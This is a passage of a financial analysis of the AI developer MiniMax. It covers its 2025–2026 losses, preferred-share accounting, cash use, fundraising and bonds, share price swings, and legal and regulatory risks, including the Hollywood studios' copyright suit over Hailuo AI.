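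The 2026 results look better than they were because these charges ended. MiniMax reported a loss of $358.0 million for the first half of 2026, 11% less than a year earlier. Without the fair value loss in either period, the loss rose 120%, from $148.3 million to $327.0 million. The company listed both the reported and the adjusted loss in its August highlights, after listing only the adjusted loss in March.

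The loss per share is even harder to compare. It was $17.23 for 2025 because MiniMax divided the whole loss by its 108.7 million ordinary shares. The preferred shares increased the loss but were not included in the share count. Dividing the loss by all 280.1 million shares would have given $6.68 per share. In the first half of 2026, the share count included the converted preferred shares, and the loss per share fell to $1.18 from $3.70 a year earlier.

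A smaller charge of this kind could return. MiniMax issued HK$6.5 billion of new convertible bonds in July 2026. If it carries them at fair value, as it did with its earlier ones, a rising share price will again increase the reported loss.

### Was it a real loss?

The charge is almost no help in judging MiniMax's apps and models, because it is unrelated to what customers paid or what computing power cost. It grew because the company's prospects improved. MiniMax adds it back in full when it calculates the cash its operations used. Leaving it out of the adjusted net loss is therefore easier to defend than leaving out share-based pay.

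The charge does, however, reflect a gain that went to the preferred shareholders and not to the founders and other ordinary shareholders. The preferred shareholders paid about $1.55 billion for shares that were worth $3.6 billion at the end of 2025, a gain of just over $2 billion. If MiniMax had borrowed the same money at a fixed interest rate, the lenders would have received their interest and the ordinary shareholders would have kept the rest of the increase. Lenders were unlikely to offer such a loan to a young company with heavy losses and little revenue, but the comparison shows why the accounts treat the investors' gain as a cost to the other owners.

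"Loss" is still a misleading word for what happened to those owners, because the founders had given up part of a gain and were no poorer than before. At $20.99 each, the 108.7 million ordinary shares were worth about $2.3 billion at the end of 2025, and none of that value appears in the accounts.

People who bought shares in the January offering did not bear the charge either. They paid HK$165 each for ordinary shares, and the company's preferred shares converted at the same time. The number of shares mattered to these buyers, because the preferred investors held 61% of the total before the offering. They could see that dilution in the share count without using the fair value loss.

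### Net liabilities of $2.65 billion

At the end of 2025, MiniMax had assets of $1,088.4 million and liabilities of $3,736.6 million. On paper, its liabilities exceeded its assets by $2,648.2 million, more than three times the $799.3 million shortfall a year earlier.

Preferred shares made up 96% of the liabilities. MiniMax's other liabilities, including bank loans and suppliers' bills, came to $139.0 million. Without the preferred shares, the company would have had net assets of $949.4 million.

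MiniMax also had to classify the preferred shares as a current liability, a category mainly for debts due within a year, because holders could convert them at any time. This made the company look as if it might need $3.6 billion at short notice, when its cash balance was $1.05 billion.

Companies normally prepare their accounts on a going-concern basis, which assumes that they will stay in business and pay their debts when due. Without that assumption, a company may have to value its assets at what they would sell for if it closed. Net liabilities on this scale would usually put the assumption in doubt, so MiniMax's directors had to justify it.

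In its accounts for September 2025, MiniMax said it expected that it would not have to pay to redeem its shares because they would convert when it listed, which had not yet happened. It also relied on a cash forecast covering at least twelve months. By the time the directors approved the annual accounts on 2 March 2026, the shares had converted and nobody could demand redemption. The directors concluded that MiniMax had enough working capital for the next twelve months.

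Ernst & Young would have had to draw attention to any material uncertainty about the company's survival. Its audit report contains no such warning.

On 30 June 2026 MiniMax had net assets of $1,346.7 million, an improvement of $3,994.9 million since December. The conversion added $3,628.6 million. Most of the rest was money raised in the share offering, less the half-year's loss.

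## Cash, new capital and the share price

MiniMax's operations used $279.6 million of cash in 2025, up from $258.5 million in 2024. That was only 15% of the reported loss, because the fair value loss cost the company no cash. It was still more than the adjusted net loss of $250.9 million:

| $ million | 2025 |
|---|---|
| Adjusted net loss | −250.9 |
| Interest income and investment gains taken out | −36.7 |
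| Listing expenses | −6.9 |
| Depreciation and other small items | +3.2 |
| Changes in bills, advance payments and restricted cash | +6.3 |
| Interest received | +5.3 |
| **Cash used in operations** | **−279.6** |

(The lines differ from the total by $0.1 million because of rounding.)

Most of the gap comes from the company's investments. Investment gains reduce the adjusted loss, but operating cash flow excludes them, except for interest received.

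The timing of payments had little effect on MiniMax's cash flow in 2025. Customers paid $6.0 million more in advance and MiniMax owed its suppliers $6.5 million more, but other changes offset much of this. Payment timing had a much larger effect in 2026.

### How long the money would have lasted

The main movements in MiniMax's cash balance during 2025 were:

| $ million | 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cash balance at start of year | 880.6 |
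| Used in operations | −279.6 |
| Preferred shares sold | +426.3 |
| New bank loans less repayments | +16.0 |
| Convertible bonds repaid | −14.7 |
| Gains on investment products | +27.3 |
| Other | −5.4 |
| **Cash balance at end of year** | **1,050.3** |

Without the sale of preferred shares, the balance would have fallen by $256.5 million.

Operations used an average of $23.3 million of cash a month in 2025. At that rate, $1,050.3 million would have lasted 45 months, until about September 2029. The January 2026 listing brought in about $694 million more, which would have extended that period to more than six years.

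Not all of MiniMax's balance was available to spend immediately. About $507.6 million was cash and cash equivalents. Another $508.5 million was in banks' investment products, including $70.0 million in long-term products that typically run 18 to 36 months. Of the rest, $20.4 million was restricted, mostly as security for bills the company had promised to pay.

### Cash used in the first half of 2026

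The company's spending rose so quickly in 2026 that the 2025 rate was soon out of date. MiniMax did not include a cash flow statement in its half-year announcement, but the balance sheet allows an estimate:

| $ million | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cash balance, 31 December 2025 | 1,050.3 |
| Listing proceeds after costs (estimate) | +694.1 |
| Increase in bank loans | +98.1 |
| Cash balance, 30 June 2026 | 1,322.8 |
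| **Cash used (estimate)** | **519.7** |

The listing proceeds are the least certain part. Excluding the conversion of the preferred shares, equity rose by $366.3 million during the half-year. Adjusting for the half-year's loss and share-based pay brings the increase to $694.1 million, which must have come almost entirely from the new shares.

Mo and Goh, reporting for Reuters in March, gave a lower figure of HK$4.8 billion ($614 million). At HK$165 a share, that is about 29.1 million shares. MiniMax's share count rose by about 33.6 million, 15% more than that. Banks that manage a listing often have an option to sell up to 15% more shares than the basic offer, so the $614 million probably excludes the proceeds from those extra shares.

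Using $614 million would lower the estimate of cash used to about $440 million. Using the listing proceeds before costs would raise it to about $537 million, because the costs would then count as spending. The best estimate is about $520 million, or $87 million a month. The same method gives $258 million for all of 2025, so monthly cash use roughly quadrupled.

The loss accounts for little more than half of the $520 million:

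| $ million | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Adjusted net loss and listing expenses | 298.8 |
| Increase in prepayments and other receivables | 249.0 |
| New equipment | 75.7 |
| Increase in unpaid customer bills | 28.4 |
| Increase in trade debts to suppliers | −112.4 |
| Other | −19.7 |
| **Cash used (estimate)** | **519.7** |

A prepayment is money a company pays before it receives a service or equipment. It reduces cash immediately but becomes an expense later. MiniMax's prepayments and other receivables rose from $17.2 million to $266.2 million in six months, and $100.8 million of the June total was long-term.

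MiniMax does not say what it paid for, but it was most likely computing power. Yan told analysts in August that a large cluster of Chinese-made chips would soon come online, according to Yicai Global's *MiniMax's Shares Rise After Chinese AI Firm Narrows Loss* (2026). Deposits on such a cluster, or on long rental contracts, would fit both the size of the increase and the long-term part.

If so, the adjusted loss for the half-year understated how fast MiniMax was committing money. Later results will include the cost of the computing power as the company uses it.

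MiniMax also put off paying suppliers for part of its spending, and its trade debts to them almost tripled, from $57.7 million to $170.1 million. The new bank loans were mainly in yuan and unsecured, and MiniMax said they were for working capital.

### The July 2026 fundraising

The June balance would have lasted about 15 months at $87 million a month. Two weeks after the half-year ended, MiniMax raised about $2.03 billion, more than the $1.55 billion it had raised in total from private investors before its listing.

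About $1.2 billion of this came from a placing, a quick sale of new shares to selected investors. Morgan Stanley and UBS placed 35.6 million shares at HK$268 each, for HK$9.54 billion before costs. The other $0.8 billion came from HK$6.5 billion of convertible bonds.

The placing price was 9.9% below the previous day's closing price of HK$297.40, according to MiniMax's *根据一般授权配售35,600,000新A类股份* (2026). Buyers of a large block usually expect a discount. The shares had also just fallen, so the discount was larger, at 19.5%, against the average closing price of the previous five trading days, HK$333.08.

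At the 2 March closing price of HK$752.50, MiniMax would have needed to sell about 12.7 million shares to raise the same amount, instead of 35.6 million.

The new shares made up 10.2% of all shares after the placing. Yan's stake fell from 25.2% to 22.7%, according to MiniMax's *根据一般授权完成配售35,600,000股新A类股份* (2026). Control hardly changed, because the founders' special shares carry extra votes and the placing shares carry only 3.3% of the votes on most matters.

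By August, the placing and the bonds had used 88% of the shares that MiniMax's board could issue without asking shareholders again. That month, MiniMax asked them to approve a new limit of about 69.8 million shares, arguing that it might otherwise miss good opportunities to raise money before the next annual meeting in June 2027. Selling that many shares at HK$314, the price the day after the request, would have raised HK$21.9 billion. At the 7 December price of HK$175.20, it would raise HK$12.2 billion.

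### What the bonds commit MiniMax to

A convertible bond is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares at a fixed price. MiniMax's bonds pay no interest, and holders can convert them at HK$335 a share. Investors accepted the lack of interest because they would profit if the share price rose well above HK$335 and could otherwise ask for their money back.

Suppose an investor holds bonds with a face value of HK$335,000 that convert into 1,000 shares. At a share price of HK$400, those shares are worth HK$400,000, so converting is worthwhile. At HK$175.20, they are worth HK$175,200, so the investor does better to wait for repayment.

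If no bondholders convert their bonds into shares, MiniMax has to repay HK$6.5 billion (about $829 million) in 2027, equal to 63% of the group's cash balance at the end of June 2026. A subsidiary issued the bonds, but the parent company guarantees them unconditionally, so it must pay if the subsidiary doesn't.

No holders had converted by the end of October, according to MiniMax's *截至二零二六年十月三十一日止月份之股份发行人的证券变动月报表* (2026). The share price would have to rise 91% from its 7 December level to reach HK$335.

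Unlike the preferred shares, which converted automatically at the listing, the bonds will become shares only if their holders choose to convert.

The bonds shorten the time that the company's money could last. These calculations start from the balance at the end of June 2026:

| Assumption | Money available, $ million | Use per month, $ million | Lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No July fundraising | 1,323 | 87 | 15 months |
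| With the July money | 3,349 | 87 | 39 months |
| Planned extra spending added | 3,349 | 179 | 19 months |
| Bonds also repaid in cash | 2,519 | 179 | 14 months |

The extra spending is the planned $92.6 million a month for infrastructure and research. The last two rows are probably too pessimistic, because the $87 million already includes large prepayments and equipment purchases that the planned spending may partly replace. Higher gross profit would also help, although it was only $3.5 million a month in the first half of 2026.

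Even with the money from July, MiniMax would probably need to refinance the bonds, sell more shares or spend less than planned during 2027 if its share price stays below HK$335.

### The end of Pre-Commercial status

The annual results also changed MiniMax's status on the stock exchange. The exchange classed it as a "Pre-Commercial Company" when it listed because its 2024 revenue was below the HK$250 million threshold in Chapter 18C. Its 2025 revenue was about HK$618 million.

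MiniMax applied for the change after publishing its results, and announced the exchange's approval on 13 March. Five days later its short name on the exchange changed from MINIMAX-WP to MINIMAX-W. The "P" was a warning to investors that the company was pre-commercial, and the "W" marks its unequal voting rights.

The approval also changed when some shareholders could sell. A lock-up bars a shareholder from selling for a set time after a listing, and Chapter 18C sets shorter lock-ups for commercial companies. MiniMax's *The Stock Exchange's Approval of the Company as a Commercial Company* gives the new end dates:

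| Shareholders | Shares, million | Share of company in March 2026 | Lock-up ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan Junjie | 79.1 | 25.2% | 8 January 2027 |
| Yun Yeyi | 10.8 | 3.5% | 8 January 2027 |
| Two other executive directors | 1.6 | 0.5% | 8 January 2027 |
| miHoYo, a game developer | 17.9 | 5.7% | 8 July 2026 |
| IDG, an investment firm | 7.8 | 2.5% | 8 July 2026 |

The first important date was 8 July, two days before MiniMax announced the placing. On 9 July the shares closed 13% below their average for the previous four trading days. Investors may have expected miHoYo and IDG to sell, but there is no evidence that either did. Besides being subject to the exchange's rules, both had voluntarily undertaken to hold their shares.

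The lock-up on the founders' and directors' shares ends in January 2027. Their 91.5 million shares were worth about HK$16 billion on 7 December. Yan would give up some control by selling, so a large sale is far from certain.

### The share price in 2026

MiniMax's shares rose to about six times their offer price within two months of listing, then lost most of that value:

| 2026 | Share price, HK$ | Compared with the offer price |
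|---|---|---|
| January offer | 165 | – |
| 9 January, close | 345 | +109% |
| 2 March, close | 752.50 | +356% |
| 9 March, close | 997 | +504% |
| 9 July, close | 297.40 | +80% |
| 10 July, placing | 268 | +62% |
| 27 August, midday | 314 | +90% |
| 4 December, close | about 155 | −6% |
| 7 December, midday | 175.20 | +6% |

The 9 March price comes from Stock Analysis' data page *MiniMax Group Inc. (HKG:0100)*, which records a 23.8% rise that day. CnTechPost put the rise from the listing to 2 March at about 235%, but the rise from the offer price was 356%.

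The share price may have swung so widely partly because few shares were available. The listing sold only about 11% of the company, and lock-ups kept many of the other shares off the market. When few shares can be traded, moderate buying or selling moves the price a long way. The end of the July lock-ups and the placing then increased the supply.

On 27 August, the day after the half-year results, the shares rose by as much as 7.3% before settling at HK$314 by midday. Yicai Global attributed the rise to a smaller loss and higher revenue. The loss shrank only because the charges on preferred shares ended, so it is a weak reason for the rise.

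The share price then fell at least 50% by early December. MiniMax had new debt to repay and planned to issue more shares, and DeepSeek had cut its prices in September. Any of these could have worried investors, but these facts don't show how much each contributed to the fall.

Part of the movement came from changes in how investors saw the whole industry. Zhipu, another Chinese developer of language models listed in Hong Kong, often moved in the same direction on the same day. 每日经济新闻's *港股MiniMax飙升48%，智谱上涨20%* (2026) and 每日经济新闻's *港股大模型概念短线走高，MINIMAX涨逾15%，智谱涨逾5%* (2026), together with the paper's earlier headlines, give these moves:

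| 2026 | MiniMax | Zhipu |
|---|---|---|
| 23 June | down over 8% | down over 15% |
| 15 July | up 13% | up 8% |
| 21 August | up over 14% | up over 11% |
| 15 October | down over 10% | down over 10% |
| 3 December | up over 15% | up over 5% |
| 4 December | up 48% | up 20% |

Most of these are moves during the day, and the closing changes may have been smaller. A newspaper is also more likely to report days when both share prices moved sharply, so the list exaggerates how closely they followed each other.

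The December rise is easier to trace to MiniMax itself, which released M4 on 3 December. M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters and uses 66 billion of them per token, almost three times as many as M3. According to *大模型龙头，暴涨超18%* (伊, 2026), Yan said M4 was probably the best model in China, but that the company had given it only 50 points in its own assessment.

M4 can also run on Chinese chips from Huawei and Alibaba, although MiniMax did not train it on them. This matters to investors because the fast memory that AI chips need is scarce in China. MiniMax moved part of the model's record of earlier text from this memory to ordinary solid-state drives, so each chip can serve more requests.

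每日经济新闻's *股价大涨超40%！MiniMax，重磅发布* (2026) reports that one Huawei chip can generate 1,589 M4 tokens a second. That is about 5.7 million tokens an hour, which would bring in about $18 at the overseas list price of $3.10 per million output tokens. Revenue would be lower whenever the chip was partly idle or customers paid a flat rate. MiniMax has not disclosed the chip's hourly cost.

The shares rose for a third day on 7 December, when MiniMax joined the Hang Seng China Enterprises Index. Funds that track an index have to buy the companies in it, but some of that buying probably came earlier, because Hang Seng had announced the change on 20 November.

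At 10:25 that morning the shares stood at HK$178.50, up nearly 15%, according to 第一财经's *MINIMAX-W股价一度涨超18%* (2026). That implies a close of about HK$155 on 4 December. If the shares closed up 40% that day, they had closed at about HK$111 on 3 December, a third below the offer price and almost 90% below the March high.

### What the price implied

A company's market value is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. Investors often divide it by annual revenue to compare companies that have no profits:

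| 2026 | Market value, $ billion | Multiple of a year's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| January offer | 6.6 | 84 |
| 2 March | 30.2 | 382 |
| 9 March | 40.0 | 506 |
| 27 August | 14.0 | 85 |
| 7 December | 7.9 | 48 |

The first three rows use 2025 revenue, and the last two use revenue for the twelve months to June 2026, which was $165.2 million.

On 2 March, investors valued MiniMax at HK$236 billion, about 380 times its 2025 revenue. Suppose the company eventually keeps 20% of its revenue as profit and investors then pay 25 times its yearly profit. It would be worth five times its revenue, so it would need revenue of about $6 billion, or 76 times the 2025 figure, to justify the March price. The true requirement was higher, because investors would also need a return for the years of waiting and new shares would reduce each holder's stake.

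MiniMax's valuation looks less extreme when compared with ARR. Its March value was about 200 times the $150 million ARR it reported for February. On 7 December, its value was about 10 times the $800 million ARR it reported for August, though that ARR figure may overstate lasting revenue.

The December value also includes a large amount of cash. Adding the July money to the June balance and subtracting the bonds and bank loans leaves about $2.4 billion, or 30% of the market value. MiniMax has since spent some of it, so the proportion is now smaller.

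The multiple fell from 382 to 48 mostly because the share price fell. Market value dropped by 74% between 2 March and 7 December, while revenue over the latest twelve months roughly doubled. An investor who bought in March and correctly predicted MiniMax's growth could still have lost more than three quarters of their money.

MiniMax remained much smaller than the largest American developers. Mo and Goh reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025. That was more than 130 times MiniMax's ARR in February 2026, and 25 times its ARR in August.

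## Legal claims and limits on access to markets

Several of MiniMax's subsidiaries are defending claims that they infringed intellectual property rights. In a note to the half-year accounts, MiniMax wrote that its directors could not predict whether the subsidiaries would win, or how much they might owe in damages. The company therefore made no provision for the claims at 30 June 2026, and it had made none at the end of 2025.

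The note does not name MiniMax's opponents or give any amounts. The best-documented case is a suit that Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery filed in California over Hailuo AI. MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that iQIYI, a Chinese video-streaming company, has also taken legal action against Chinese AI start-ups, including MiniMax, over how they train their models and the content the models generate.

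### When a claim becomes a liability

A provision is a liability of uncertain amount or timing. Under IAS 37, the IFRS standard on provisions, a company must record one if a past event has left it with an obligation that it will more likely than not have to pay, and if it can estimate the amount reliably. It records the expense at once, even if it pays years later.

If payment is possible but not probable, the company has a contingent liability, which it describes in the notes but leaves off the balance sheet. If the chance of paying is remote, it need not mention the claim.

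Suppose someone sues a company for $10 million. If its lawyers think it will probably lose and have to pay $4 million, the company records a $4 million expense. If they put the chance of losing at 30%, the company records no expense but discloses the case.

MiniMax's explanation does not fit these categories neatly. Under IAS 37, directors are expected to judge which outcome is more likely, using the available evidence and their lawyers' advice, and cases where no reliable estimate is possible are meant to be extremely rare. But companies have good reason to be vague about lawsuits because their opponents read the accounts, and the standard allows them to withhold details that would seriously damage their position. The missing provision is therefore weak evidence about MiniMax's chances of winning.

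The half-year announcement is also inconsistent. Eleven pages before the note about the claims, MiniMax wrote that "the Company had no material contingent liabilities". The announcement defines "the Company" as the parent alone, so the sentence could be true if only subsidiaries face claims. But MiniMax also uses "the Company" when it gives the number of employees and the ratio of liabilities to assets, which both cover the whole group. MiniMax may have judged the claims too small to be material, although it did not say so. The annual report has the same sentence for the end of 2025.

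A provision for legal claims would increase both the reported loss and the adjusted net loss, because MiniMax's adjusted measure does not exclude such claims.

### The film studios' suit

On 16 September 2025, twelve companies belonging to the three studio groups sued MiniMax, its Shanghai company Shanghai Xiyu Jizhi Technology, and Nanonoble, a Singapore company that collects payments for Hailuo AI subscriptions.

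Disney's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) alleges that MiniMax copied the plaintiff studios' films and programmes to train Hailuo AI. It also alleges that the service produces new copies, because a subscriber who types a short request for Darth Vader or the Minions receives a video of that character with MiniMax's branding.

The studios mainly claim direct infringement, meaning that MiniMax made the copies itself. They also claim secondary infringement, in case MiniMax argues that its users made the copies. A company can be liable for its users' copying if it encourages the copying, or if it can control the copying and profits from it. As evidence of encouragement, the studios cite advertisements for Hailuo AI that show their characters, including the Joker on Instagram and a Minion on WeChat.

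On control, the studios point out that Hailuo AI already refuses requests for violence or nudity. It also rewrites users' requests by default before passing them to the model. They argue that MiniMax could use the same kind of tools to block the studios' characters, as some competitors do.

The studios' lawyers had sent MiniMax a letter on 27 August 2025, listing about 50 characters. According to the complaint, MiniMax gave no substantive reply and the videos continued. The studios cite this to argue that the infringement was wilful, which would raise the maximum damages fivefold. But they sued 20 days after the letter, so MiniMax had little time to build a filter.

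MiniMax denied the allegations in its listing document that December, according to MLex's *MiniMax rejects Hollywood copyright claims as it pushes for Hong Kong IPO* (2025). It later asked the court to dismiss the case. MLex's *MiniMax, Nanonoble push for dismissal of studios' US copyright case* (2026) summarises two of its arguments:

- The studios had not identified any copying or model development in the United States, and only speculated that the collection of training data had touched American servers.
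- Users, and not Nanonoble, choose what each video contains.

The first argument could matter a lot later, because US copyright law generally does not cover copying abroad. If MiniMax collected its data and trained its models entirely outside the United States, the training claim could fail. The claim about finished videos would be harder to defeat this way, since MiniMax delivers them to American subscribers. The studios also say that Cloudflare, which speeds up websites, stores copies on its US servers.

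### Where the case stands

By 19 December 2025, more than 90 days had passed since the studios filed the suit, and the judge threatened to dismiss it on procedural grounds. The studios answered that formally delivering the complaint in China and Singapore could take eight to 24 months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Disney, Warner Urge Judge Against Tossing AI-Copyright Lawsuit*. They could have sued again after a dismissal at that stage.

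On 22 May 2026 Judge Stanley Blumenfeld Jr. refused to dismiss the case. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), a law firm's summary of the ruling, explains how the court dealt with each of the defendants' objections.

The court rejected the defendants' argument that an American court had no authority over them. It held that their application to register "MINIMAX" as a US trademark was enough of a connection with the country at this stage. The court also rejected their argument that the studios had not shown they owned copyrights in the characters separately from the films. It said that copyright protects sufficiently distinctive characters as well as films, and that the complaint identified dozens of such characters.

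The third objection was that the studios had not adequately described the infringement. The court found that sample videos made by the studios' lawyers were enough to support the claim that Hailuo AI "readily produces infringing images when prompted". It also accepted the advertisements as support for the secondary claim. MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026) reported that the judge wrote that the studios had plausibly alleged "widespread, intentional acts" of infringement.

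The word "plausibly" matters because, when a defendant asks for dismissal, a US court generally assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim. The studios still have to prove those facts, and MiniMax can dispute them. Bloomberg Law's *Disney’s Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026) described the result as permission for the claims to move forward.

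The May ruling appears to be the latest reported decision, so as of December 2026 the case seems to be continuing, with no finding on whether MiniMax infringed. In June, five weeks after the ruling, MiniMax decided to make no provision. That decision is consistent with the ruling, which kept MiniMax from getting out of the case early but did not establish that it would probably lose.

### What damages could cost

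The studios can ask for their actual losses and MiniMax's profits from the infringement. They can instead choose statutory damages, which US law sets as an amount per work, so they would not have to prove what the copying cost them.

The court would normally set statutory damages between $750 and $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The number of videos that users made does not multiply the award. By MiniMax's count, the exhibits to the complaint list about 500 registered films and television programmes. The table shows the range of possible awards for 500 works and, for comparison, for 50. It is not a forecast:

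| Award per work | 50 works | 500 works | 500 works as a share of 2025 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $750, the usual minimum | $0.04 million | $0.4 million | 0.5% |
| $30,000, the usual maximum | $1.5 million | $15 million | 19% |
| $150,000, the maximum if wilful | $7.5 million | $75 million | 95% |

The number of works could be important in the dispute. Darth Vader, for example, appears in several registered films, so the court would have to decide how many works a video of him infringes. The total could exceed $75 million, because the studios describe their lists as "non-exhaustive" and are also asking for interest and legal costs.

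An award of $75 million would be painful but affordable for MiniMax. It is almost as much as the company's 2025 revenue, but less than 6% of its cash balance in June 2026. MiniMax used about $75 million in cash every 26 days in the first half of 2026. If it had recorded the full award as a provision in that half-year, its adjusted net loss would have risen from $293 million to $368 million.

The studios would probably receive less by claiming MiniMax's profits. Hailuo AI had earned $19.8 million by the end of September 2025, and MiniMax could deduct its costs. The company's apps together had a gross margin below 5% in the first nine months of that year. The studios' own losses, such as licence fees they never received, could be larger, but the complaint gives no figure for them.

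### What a court order could change

The studios also want an injunction, a court order that would stop MiniMax from infringing their copyrights and from offering Hailuo AI "without appropriate copyright protection measures". MiniMax could therefore keep selling the service if it blocked the studios' characters.

Such measures can include a filter that refuses requests naming a protected character and a check of the finished video before the user sees it. The check is needed because users can describe a character without naming it. Checking every video would add to the cost of inference, and some users might leave if they could no longer make videos of famous characters. The studios say these characters attract subscribers, but they do not estimate how many.

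MiniMax could also pay for licenses, which some owners of films and characters have begun to grant to AI developers. The fees would turn an uncertain legal cost into a regular expense and reduce Hailuo AI's margin.

A ruling against the training itself would be more serious, because MiniMax might have to remove the disputed material and retrain its video models. A similar claim over the newer video model, H3, would be especially hard to resolve, because MiniMax cannot recall the copies people have downloaded or make those people use a filter.

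MiniMax does not publish Hailuo AI's revenue from the United States, but its earlier figures put an upper limit on it. In the first nine months of 2025, Hailuo AI brought in about a third of the company's revenue, and American customers brought in $10.9 million, or 20.4%. If Hailuo AI's share of American revenue was the same as its share of the total, it earned about $3.6 million there, or 7% of the company's revenue. Even if all American revenue had come from Hailuo AI, an order closing it in the United States would have removed no more than 20.4% of the company's revenue.

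### Anthropic's accusation

Like the studios, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has objected to how MiniMax trains its models. In February 2026 it accused MiniMax of improperly using Claude's outputs to train them.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers often do this with their own models, for example to make a small, cheap model imitate a large one. It is contentious when the stronger model belongs to a competitor. Anthropic's terms restrict the use of Claude's outputs to build competing models, so its complaint is mainly about a breach of those terms, whereas the studios' complaint is about copyright.

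The accusation comes from a competitor and is not a legal finding. The note in MiniMax's half-year accounts covers only disputes in which its subsidiaries are respondents, so an accusation made outside a legal case would not appear there.

If Anthropic is right, some of the progress that MiniMax attributes to efficient research came from another developer's work, and its research spending understates the cost of building the same models independently. Losing access to Claude's outputs could then make future models more expensive or slower to develop. The accounts cannot show whether MiniMax's progress relied on those outputs.

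In September 2026 three US security agencies also accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The advisory is a warning and imposes no penalties. But one of the six is Alibaba, MiniMax's shareholder and cloud supplier, so any penalties against Alibaba could disrupt MiniMax's business even if they did not target MiniMax.

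### Selling Chinese models in the United States

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees called American companies' growing use of Chinese models a security risk. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs cannot impose such a ban themselves, and their report does not stop American companies from buying MiniMax's services.

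A ban on federal work could still affect sales to private customers. A software company with both government and commercial clients might drop Chinese models altogether, because keeping two versions of its product would cost more. Some customers may also avoid MiniMax before any rule exists if they expect to have to replace its models later.

The effect would depend on how customers use the models. A ban on running downloaded models would not reduce current revenue, though MiniMax could lose some future paying customers. Losing an American company that buys tokens through the Open Platform would reduce revenue immediately.

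MiniMax earned 60.8% of its revenue outside mainland China in the first half of 2026, but neither its annual nor its half-year accounts list American revenue separately. The last published figure, in the draft prospectus, is $10.9 million for nine months, which was 28% of revenue outside mainland China in that period. If that share still held in the first half of 2026, MiniMax earned about $19.8 million in the United States, or 17% of its total revenue.

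At its gross margin of 17.9%, MiniMax would have lost about $3.5 million in gross profit without any of that revenue, a small amount compared with its adjusted loss of $293 million. The immediate cost would be higher if MiniMax had to keep paying for rented machines it no longer needed. The greater damage would be to future growth, since American revenue in the first nine months of 2025 was almost four times that of a year earlier.

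The published figures may also understate MiniMax's dependence on the United States. Customer A is probably an advertising intermediary in Singapore, and some of its payments may be for advertisements that Americans see in Talkie. A US restriction on the app would reduce that revenue too.

MiniMax also relies on American companies to reach its customers. According to Disney, MiniMax distributes Hailuo AI through Apple's and Google's app stores, and website users must sign in with an Apple or Google account. Stripe processes payments from customers in the United States. A rule barring these companies from serving MiniMax would restrict it much more than a ban on federal use, and could also reduce sales in other countries if it applied to Apple's and Google's services worldwide.
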